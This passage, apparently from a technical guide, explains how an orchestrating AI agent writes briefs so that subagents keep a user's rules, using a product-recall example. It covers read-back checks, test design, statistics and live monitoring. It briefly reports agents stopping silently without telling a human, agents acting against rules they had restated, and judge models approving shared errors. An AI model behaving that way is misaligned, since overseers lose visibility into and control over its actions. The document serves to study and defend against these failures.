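These conditions assume that delay is at worst a nuisance, so they don't cover emergencies such as the smoking kettle.

Sometimes the subagent can change the action so that a mistake does less harm. For example, OpenAI recommends that an agent asked to delete a user's old promotional emails offer to archive them instead, and show the user a list before unsubscribing from newsletters. In the recall, the list checker could draft the forty test emails without sending them, so that a person can approve them all at once.

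OpenAI placed this advice about side effects among its fixed rules in 2025, but Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 version puts it at the user's level, where an explicit instruction can override it. If a brief has the same authority as a user's message, a careless line such as "don't worry about side effects" could make the subagent less cautious. The orchestrator shouldn't include such a line unless the user did.

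A subagent's question goes first to the orchestrator, which may know the answer from the conversation. If it doesn't, it should ask the user instead of guessing, since the subagent would probably take a guess for the user's decision. The orchestrator should also record the answer beside the rule it clarifies. Otherwise, other subagents may ask the same question or guess.

### Whether agents actually ask

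Telling a subagent to ask if anything is unclear helps only if it notices that something is unclear. Huang and colleagues' estimates imply that, when a constraint in *AM-Bench* was ambiguous, complete answers to the agents' questions would have prevented only about one violation in thirteen. In the other twelve, the agent either didn't ask or asked about something that wouldn't have helped. The orchestrator should therefore name the doubtful cases it can foresee, for example, "Ask me before you send anything to check whether an address works."

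Agents also respond differently to a problem they already know about. In Zhang's experiment, every agent learned from the first message that the tests contradicted each other and that no repair could pass them. The agents could ask for clarification, escalate to a human, refuse, stop or carry on. The table shows how many runs included an escalation when nobody had offered a forged permission or described what another agent had done.

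| Model | Strict prompt, limited tools | Strict prompt, free tools | Prompt with a "stop" instruction, limited tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6 of 6 | 7 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 7 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3 of 6 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

The last column shows results for a prompt that told agents to stop if they found the tests logically flawed. The strict prompt forbade changes to the tests but didn't tell agents what to do about a flawed one. Fable escalated every time under the strict prompt and never under the prompt that told it to stop, though it still didn't change any tests. Mixed teams that shared a message board showed the same pattern, with 15 escalations in seven runs under the strict prompt and one in seven runs under the other.

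The "stop" line may not account for the whole difference, because the two prompts differed in other ways and Zhang treats the earliest runs as a rough baseline. But it is the most plausible cause, because Fable did almost exactly what the line told it to. A developer might add such a line as a safety measure without realising that the agent will then end its run quietly instead of reporting to a human. The kettle subagent could likewise stop at the first doubtful address, and the orchestrator wouldn't know why the list was short. The line could instead say "Stop and tell me which rule blocked you and what you had finished", which is only slightly longer, but Zhang didn't test that wording.

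Counting escalations can overstate how well agents deal with a conflict. One group of teams made up only of GPT-5.6 Sol agents escalated ten times, but all ten escalations came from a single run and concerned a broken editing tool, not the contradictory test. The experiment also can't show how often agents ask needlessly, because every task was impossible. To measure that, a tester has to include tasks with nothing unclear and count the questions agents ask about them.

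Needless questions waste time, and OpenAI warns that asking users to confirm trivial actions could train them to approve everything. A user who has just approved thirty harmless database searches may approve the test email without reading the question.

Developers can't easily look up how a particular model behaves. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* points out that OpenAI's published assessment of GPT-5.3 Codex covered destructive actions but didn't clearly evaluate whether the model pauses to ask for clarification when it should.

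### Reading the rule back

The orchestrator can check for misreadings before the work starts by having the subagent restate the rule and apply it to a case. This practice, called read-back, comes from jobs where people give instructions by voice. Pilots repeat a clearance to the air traffic controller, and nurses repeat a doctor's spoken order, so that the controller or doctor can catch a wrong number or a misheard name.

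A subagent receives the brief exactly as the orchestrator wrote it, so if it repeats "Don't contact customers until legal has signed off", the orchestrator learns only that the sentence arrived. A paraphrase reveals a little more, but "I won't contact any customers before legal approves" still doesn't show what the subagent thinks "contact" means. The orchestrator learns most by asking how the subagent would apply the rule to a specific case.

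The case has to be one that different readings would decide differently. The question about the toaster is a poor choice for finding out which reason the subagent has in mind, because the reply is acceptable whether the issue is the regulator or consent. The test email is much better:

| The subagent's answer about the test email | What the orchestrator learns |
|---|---|
| "I'd send it, because it doesn't mention the fault" | It thinks the rule is about keeping the fault secret |
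| "I wouldn't, because some of these people may not have agreed to messages" | It thinks the rule is about consent |
| "I wouldn't, because any email is contact" | It is going by the wording, and may think it's free to phone the retailer |
| "I'm not sure, and I'd ask you" | It has noticed the ambiguity |

The second and third answers lead to the same action, so the orchestrator needs the subagent's explanation as well as its decision. If the brief already says what to do about the test email, the orchestrator should pick another case, such as a letter asking owners to confirm their address, so that the subagent can't copy the answer from the brief.

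There seem to be no published tests of read-back between agents, but the experiments described earlier showed that models can identify a rule, or promise to follow it, and then act differently. Similarly, the company commanders in Shattuck and Woods's experiment had briefed their orders back before the surprises came, and many of their responses still didn't match what their superiors expected. A correct read-back is therefore weak evidence that the subagent will follow the rule later. A wrong read-back is more useful, because the orchestrator can correct the misunderstanding before any email goes out.

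If the orchestrator has misunderstood the user in the same way as the subagent, which is more likely when both run on the same model, the read-back will confirm the mistake. When an action can't be undone, the orchestrator should show the subagent's answer to the user, who can judge one concrete case in a few seconds.

Read-back takes at least one extra model call. It takes more if the subagent can return only a finished result, because the orchestrator must then run it once to get the read-back and again to do the work. The extra calls are easier to justify for a subagent with access to a customer mailbox than for one that can only search files. When the orchestrator corrects a read-back, it should add the decision to the stored rule so that later subagents receive it too.

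## A complete brief and how to test it

Suppose the kettle company's legal team is checking who consented to messages. The user explained this in an email near the start of a long conversation and stated the rule itself an hour later. The orchestrator now has to hand over the contact list. In a hurry, it might write this:

> Clean up the recall contact list and confirm which batches we sold. We need working addresses by noon. Legal hasn't signed off yet but should this afternoon, so keep to what we agreed about contacting people.

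These 40 words refer to an agreement that the subagent never saw, and they don't forbid anything.

### The brief in full

A careful orchestrator could write this instead:

> Task: Check the recall contact list against past delivery records, and find out how many kettles from the faulty batches each retailer sold. Return a spreadsheet by noon, with each address marked confirmed or unconfirmed.
>
> Purpose: The user wants the faulty kettles out of people's kitchens quickly, so keep owners on the list even if they have only a postal address.
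>
> Rule: You must follow this rule, in the user's words: "Don't contact customers until legal has signed off."
>
> Status and owner: Contacting customers is blocked because legal hadn't signed off at 10:15. Only a decision by the user, or legal's approval to contact customers recorded in the approvals log, can change that. Follow the rule even if it makes the list late.
>
> Reason: The user wrote that some people on the list may never have agreed to get messages from us, and that the consent records may be wrong.
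>
> Decided cases: The user decided these two cases, which are examples and not a full list. Don't write to a customer to ask whether a toaster arrived. If the same customer asks us about the toaster, you may answer.
>
> Permissions: You can read the customer database, delivery records and mailbox, phone retailers, and save emails as drafts for me to send. Don't ask another agent to do anything you aren't allowed to do.
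>
> When to ask: Ask me before you use any other way to reach people on the list, such as a letter, and carry on with the rest while you wait. If a message describes a dangerous kettle, tell the duty safety manager at once.

The brief is 246 words long without the labels. It omits the rule against moving customer data off the company's servers because the orchestrator has also taken away the web browser, which leaves the subagent no easy way to do so.

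| Part | Words | What it should settle |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 34 | A doubtful address can go back as unconfirmed |
| Purpose | 20 | Owners without an email address stay on the list |
| Rule | 17 | The mass email about the recall has to wait |
| Status and owner | 39 | "The wording is fine" from a lawyer isn't permission, and neither is the deadline |
| Reason | 26 | Don't send the test email. Phoning a retailer is fine |
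| Decided cases | 36 | The toaster customer gets an answer |
| Permissions | 33 | Phoning a retailer is fine. A misreading produces a draft, not a sent email |
| When to ask | 41 | A letter asking owners to confirm their address needs an answer first, and a smoking kettle doesn't wait |

The last column is a prediction, because nobody seems to have tested the parts of a brief like this separately. Each added line is one more thing the subagent could overlook, and a test can show which lines are worth keeping.

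The full test below takes about two thousand runs, so it makes most sense for a template that a company reuses. For a single delegation, the orchestrator could run the brief five times on each of three doubtful cases and read the results.

### Collecting cases

The test needs perhaps 40 cases. Some can come from old logs and from questions that subagents have asked, and others from disagreements between models. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine models turn each of ten provisions of EU law into a tree of yes-or-no conditions. A solver then listed the combinations of facts on which two trees gave different results, and another model turned some of these into short stories for a legal expert to examine. For instance, the models split evenly on whether the EU's AI Act prohibits a system that sorts people by race for law enforcement. Legal commentators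 also disagree on this.

The kettle rule is small enough to do this by hand. Four factors with two options each give 16 combinations: whether the message mentions the fault, whether the recipient is a person or a shop, who wrote first, and whether the message is written or spoken. However, the method can't find a case that every model misreads in the same way.

Sets of nearly identical cases are also useful. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, Han and Kim (2026) tested how models judge whether a counsellor in a support chat followed a rule. Each set kept the counsellor's words fixed and changed one sentence from the client. That sentence gave no sign that an exception applied, said that it didn't, said that it did, or only hinted that it did. In the recall example, the fixed part could be a customer's question about a toaster, followed by "Don't email me about anything else", "Send me any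 safety news too" or "I'm moving next week, so keep me posted".

The test set should include cases where the user wants the subagent to act, or a subagent that does nothing will get a perfect score. It should also include cases where nothing is unclear, to catch needless questions. The two toaster decisions in the brief can't also be test cases, since the subagent could copy them.

### Getting the user's verdicts

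For each case, the user answers "do it", "don't" or "ask me first", without seeing what any subagent did. A model shouldn't supply these answers. *EDGEGEN* (2026), which presents a method for generating difficult test cases, describes a model that read an airline's policy and extracted the rule that baggage must not exceed the free allowance. But the policy let passengers pay $50 for each extra bag. A correct agent would have failed a test case built on that rule.

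Users can change their minds too. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) found that people grading model outputs added criteria and reinterpreted old ones as they went along. The tester can therefore ask the user to judge about ten of the cases again a week later. If the user reverses two of the ten, the rule probably isn't settled enough for any brief to convey, and the tester should drop those two cases or discuss them with the user.

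### Running the versions

The tester prepares ten versions of the brief:

- the careless brief and the full one
- six copies of the full brief, each without one part (purpose, status and owner, reason, decided cases, permissions, or when to ask)
- a no-rule control, with only the task, purpose and permissions
- a full-history control, in which the subagent inherits the whole conversation

Five fresh instances then handle each of the 40 cases under each version, for a total of 2,000 runs. The model, tools and settings stay the same. Each case needs several runs because results often differ from one run to the next. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), 42% of agent configurations finished a task in some runs but not in others. An agent that gives up early breaks no rules, so the tester should count unfinished runs separately.

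The subagent should act in a simulated mailbox instead of choosing from a list of answers. Wang and colleagues, who built the CONPACT tests of rules lost in summaries, compared the two formats on six rules. After compaction, a model complied in 49.3% of cases when it chose between two written options, but in 31.8% when it had to write its own reply or tool call (excluding replies too vague to judge). In the kettle test, a draft counts as an attempt to send.

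The no-rule control shows how often subagents do the right thing without being given the rule. In the full-history control, subagents get the whole conversation. If they match the user more often than subagents with the full brief do, the conversation contains something the brief should include.

Removing one part of a brief at a time can mislead if another part repeats what was removed. When Sun and colleagues withheld one of the four parts of a stop record, the missing part often still appeared elsewhere in the handoff. When they withheld the line about who could resolve the problem, 56.2% of the handoffs still contained all four parts. In the kettle brief, the reason and the permissions each allow the call to the retailer, so removing only one may change nothing, although removing both would matter. A part that seems useless when removed alone should be tested again with the part that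 repeats it also removed.

A further check, rewording the rule, needs no verdicts from the user. "Contact customers only after legal has signed off" means the same as the user's sentence. If a subagent decides a case differently under the two wordings, one of its decisions must be wrong. The six small models Han and Kim tested gave different verdicts on affirmative and negated versions of the same English rule in 12.1% of cases.

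### Four measures

*Retention* is the share of briefs that still contain the rule. The tester already knows which of the ten versions above contain it, so this measure is for briefs that the orchestrator writes itself from the conversation, ideally twenty or more times. A model can do the checking if it is told to judge only whether a reader could recover the rule from the text, not whether anyone followed it. Wang and colleagues had a person label 50 summaries without seeing their model's answers, and the person and the model agreed on all 50.

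*Compliance* is the share of runs in which the subagent does nothing the rule forbids. This measure works best on clear cases, such as the mass email.

*Agreement with the user's verdicts* is the share of runs on borderline cases that end in the decision the user would have made. Leaving the toaster customer waiting lowers a subagent's agreement score but not its compliance score.

*Agreement among instances* is the share of pairs of runs on the same case that end in the same decision. The table uses invented results from five runs to show how this measure differs from agreement with the user.

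| Case (illustrative) | User's verdict | What the five runs did | Agreement among instances | Agreement with the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test email | Don't | All five drafted it | 100% | 0% |
| Call to the retailer | Do it | Three called, two didn't | 40% | 60% |
| Toaster question | Do it | All five answered | 100% | 100% |
| Average | | | 80% | 53% |

In this example, the most serious error occurs in a case where the runs agree perfectly. Han and Kim saw a similar pattern across real models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite almost always repeated their own verdicts when they judged a case again. Yet on the cases where the client only hinted at an exception, Sonnet followed the literal reading of English rules 65% of the time and Gemini 52%. (Claude wrote both the rules and the labels for the intended reading, and no human reviewed them before the experiment.)

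### Effective retention

A compliance rate is hard to interpret without the controls. CONPACT therefore uses a measure called effective retention:

*ER* = (*C*<sub>after</sub> − *C*<sub>none</sub>) / (*C*<sub>restored</sub> − *C*<sub>none</sub>)

*C*<sub>after</sub> is compliance after compaction, *C*<sub>none</sub> is compliance without the rule, and *C*<sub>restored</sub> is compliance when the tester adds the rule back after the summary. To test a brief, the tester can use compliance under the orchestrator's own brief as *C*<sub>after</sub>, then add the user's exact sentence to the end of that brief and measure compliance again to get *C*<sub>restored</sub>.

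Suppose subagents comply in 62% of runs when given the orchestrator's brief, 50% when the rule is left out, and 90% when it is restored in the user's words. Then *ER* = (62 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 0.30. The brief delivers less than a third of the improvement that the user's sentence could have made, even though 62% might look passable on its own.

The ratio can fall below 0, if the brief does worse than no rule at all, or rise above 1, if the brief beats the restored rule, so it isn't a true percentage. The brief narrowly beat the restored rule in one of CONPACT's tests. The ratio is also unreliable when the rule makes little difference. If compliance were 50% without the rule and 55% with it restored, a chance change of two points in compliance with the brief would move the ratio by 0.4. A tester who finds such a small difference needs harder cases.

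### How much 40 cases can show

Suppose runs match the user's verdict 70% of the time under the careless brief (140 of 200) and 85% under the full brief (170 of 200). The estimated gain is 15 points, and if the 400 runs were independent, its 95% confidence interval would be about 7 to 23 points.

That interval is too narrow, because the five runs on one case aren't independent. They share facts and difficulty, so if one subagent drafts the test email, the others probably will too. If all five always agreed, the 200 runs would contain no more information than 40. In general, *m* runs on each of *n* cases are equivalent to about *nm* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent runs, where *ρ* is the correlation between two runs on the same case. With *ρ* at 0.8, the 200 runs are equivalent to about 48.

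Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found a large effect of this kind in a reading test with many questions about each passage. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of an average. For repeated answers to one question, he recommends averaging their scores and treating each question as a single observation.

The table shows one invented pattern of results that produces the 70% and 85%.

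| Number of cases (illustrative) | Correct runs, careless brief | Correct runs, full brief |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 10 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 2 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 4 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Both briefs should face the same cases. Otherwise one might do better only because its cases were easier. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates that on a programming test with 164 questions, two typical models need to differ by 11 points before the difference is convincing if the analysis compares only their overall scores. Comparing them question by question and averaging repeated answers reduces this to between two and four points.

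With the invented results, the method matters as follows:

| How the tester analyses the results | 95% interval for the 15-point gain |
|---|---|
| Treats all 400 runs as independent | 7 to 23 points |
| Uses one average per case, with a different set of 40 cases for each brief | −2 to 32 points |
| Uses one average per case, with the same 40 cases for both briefs | 1 to 29 points |

So the full brief is probably better, but the true gain could be tiny or twice as large as the measured one. A rougher check gives a similar result. Of the twelve cases that changed, ten improved. If the briefs were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

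The two cases that got worse are worth examining regardless of the average. The word "Blocked" may have stopped the subagent from sending replies the user wanted.

Repeating each case helps less than adding new cases. In one of Miller's examples, answering each question four times halves the variance of the average, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions. If results vary as much as the invented ones, his sample-size formula gives about 67 cases for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 15 points. Detecting a gain of 5 points would take about 600, so a small company can't expect to measure the value of every sentence in its brief.

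Even the last interval in the table may be slightly too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests with known answers and found that, with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. The usual interval fails when every answer is right, because it then shows no uncertainty. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which is 91% to 100% for 40 correct cases out of 40.

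Comparing many versions also raises the risk of a false positive. If the full brief were no different from the other nine versions, and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 37% chance of at least one apparently significant difference. The software library *evalci* (2026) corrects for this across all the comparisons, including those a tester might have left out of the report. It also helps to compare the full brief with itself, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with two samples from the same model, because any apparent gain must then be noise.

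### How a bad brief can pass

The final action may be safe even though the brief is damaged, as happened when executors had to check for authorisation but the handoffs stayed broken. The kettle subagent can only save drafts, so it can't email a customer however badly it misreads the rule. The tester therefore has to score the brief, the draft and the outcome separately. Otherwise the damage may go unnoticed, and a later subagent that can send email may be given the same brief.

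Cases can also be too easy. In CONPACT's test with rules from real programming issues, one compression method kept only 0.8% of the rules. The model tested on those compressed records still chose the permitted option 80.2% of the time, perhaps because many of the rules required what a sensible programmer would do anyway. With the rules restored, it did so 97.6% of the time. A tester who saw only the 80.2% figure could have concluded that the method preserved rules fairly well. In the kettle test, a tester learns little about the brief from any case that subagents get right under the no-rule control.

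A judge model that shares the subagent's misreading will approve its mistakes, and adding more judges helps less when they make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models shared so many errors that together they gave only about as much information as two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

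Choosing a judge from another developer may not fix this. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that models from one family can share blind spots. That is plausible, but Han and Kim found that models from the same provider agreed barely more often than models from different ones. Judges also differ in leniency. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) found that switching the judge model could change, by up to 56.1 percentage points, the share of the judge's errors that were too lenient, so the same judge should score every version of the brief.

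A judge must also see the rule it is enforcing. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), when a model revised its answers using feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the instructions, the share of constraints it satisfied fell from 84% to 70%. Simply telling the model to revise raised the share to 87%. Feedback from a judge that saw the user's request but not the constraints lowered the share nearly as much. An orchestrator that revised its briefs using such a judge's feedback could make them steadily worse.

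The kettle test mostly doesn't need a judge, because the user has already decided each case and a short program can check whether the subagent drafted a message to someone on the list. Where a judge is needed, for example to decide whether a phone call was tactful, it should have the user's rule, reason and verdicts. The user should check a sample of its scores as well as reading its explanations. One model in Han and Kim's study correctly noted that a counsellor had summarised the conversation, but then ruled that this broke a rule requiring a summary.

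Finally, a test may stop after one handoff. In the compression experiment by Sun and colleagues, the light summaries that led to no forbidden actions simulated only one handoff. The ordinary summaries, which often led to forbidden actions, simulated two, though their format also differed. If the list checker can start a helper, the tester should let it do so, save the helper's brief, and test the helper on the same cases.

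### Monitoring live briefs

Tests cover only cases that someone thought of in advance, so a company also needs to check the briefs its orchestrator writes in ordinary use. Software can do most of this checking without a model if it stores the user's rules word for word and records which tools a subagent could use to break each one. Before a subagent starts, the software looks up the subagent's tools, lists the rules it could break with them, and searches the brief for the exact text of each rule. If a rule is missing, the software pauses the delegation and returns the brief to the orchestrator.

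This check depends on a complete list of rules. Wang and colleagues' extractor is fast enough to build one in live use. It took about 13 seconds in total to process even their longest chats, which had hundreds of user messages. The list should quote the user's own sentences rather than the extractor's versions of them.

A brief can match the user's wording exactly and still weaken the rule, for example by adding that legal's approval is a formality. A reviewer should therefore compare a random sample of briefs with the conversations they came from, looking for weakened rules, invented reasons and outdated sign-offs. If the reviewer finds no faults in 100 briefs, up to about 3% of all briefs could still be faulty, at the 95% confidence level.

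The software should also log each question a subagent asks and each draft the orchestrator refuses to send. If the orchestrator refuses to send a test email, the safeguard worked but the brief probably failed, so the user should judge the case before it is added to the test set. The company should rerun the whole set whenever it changes the orchestrator's model, the subagent's model or the software that passes text between them.
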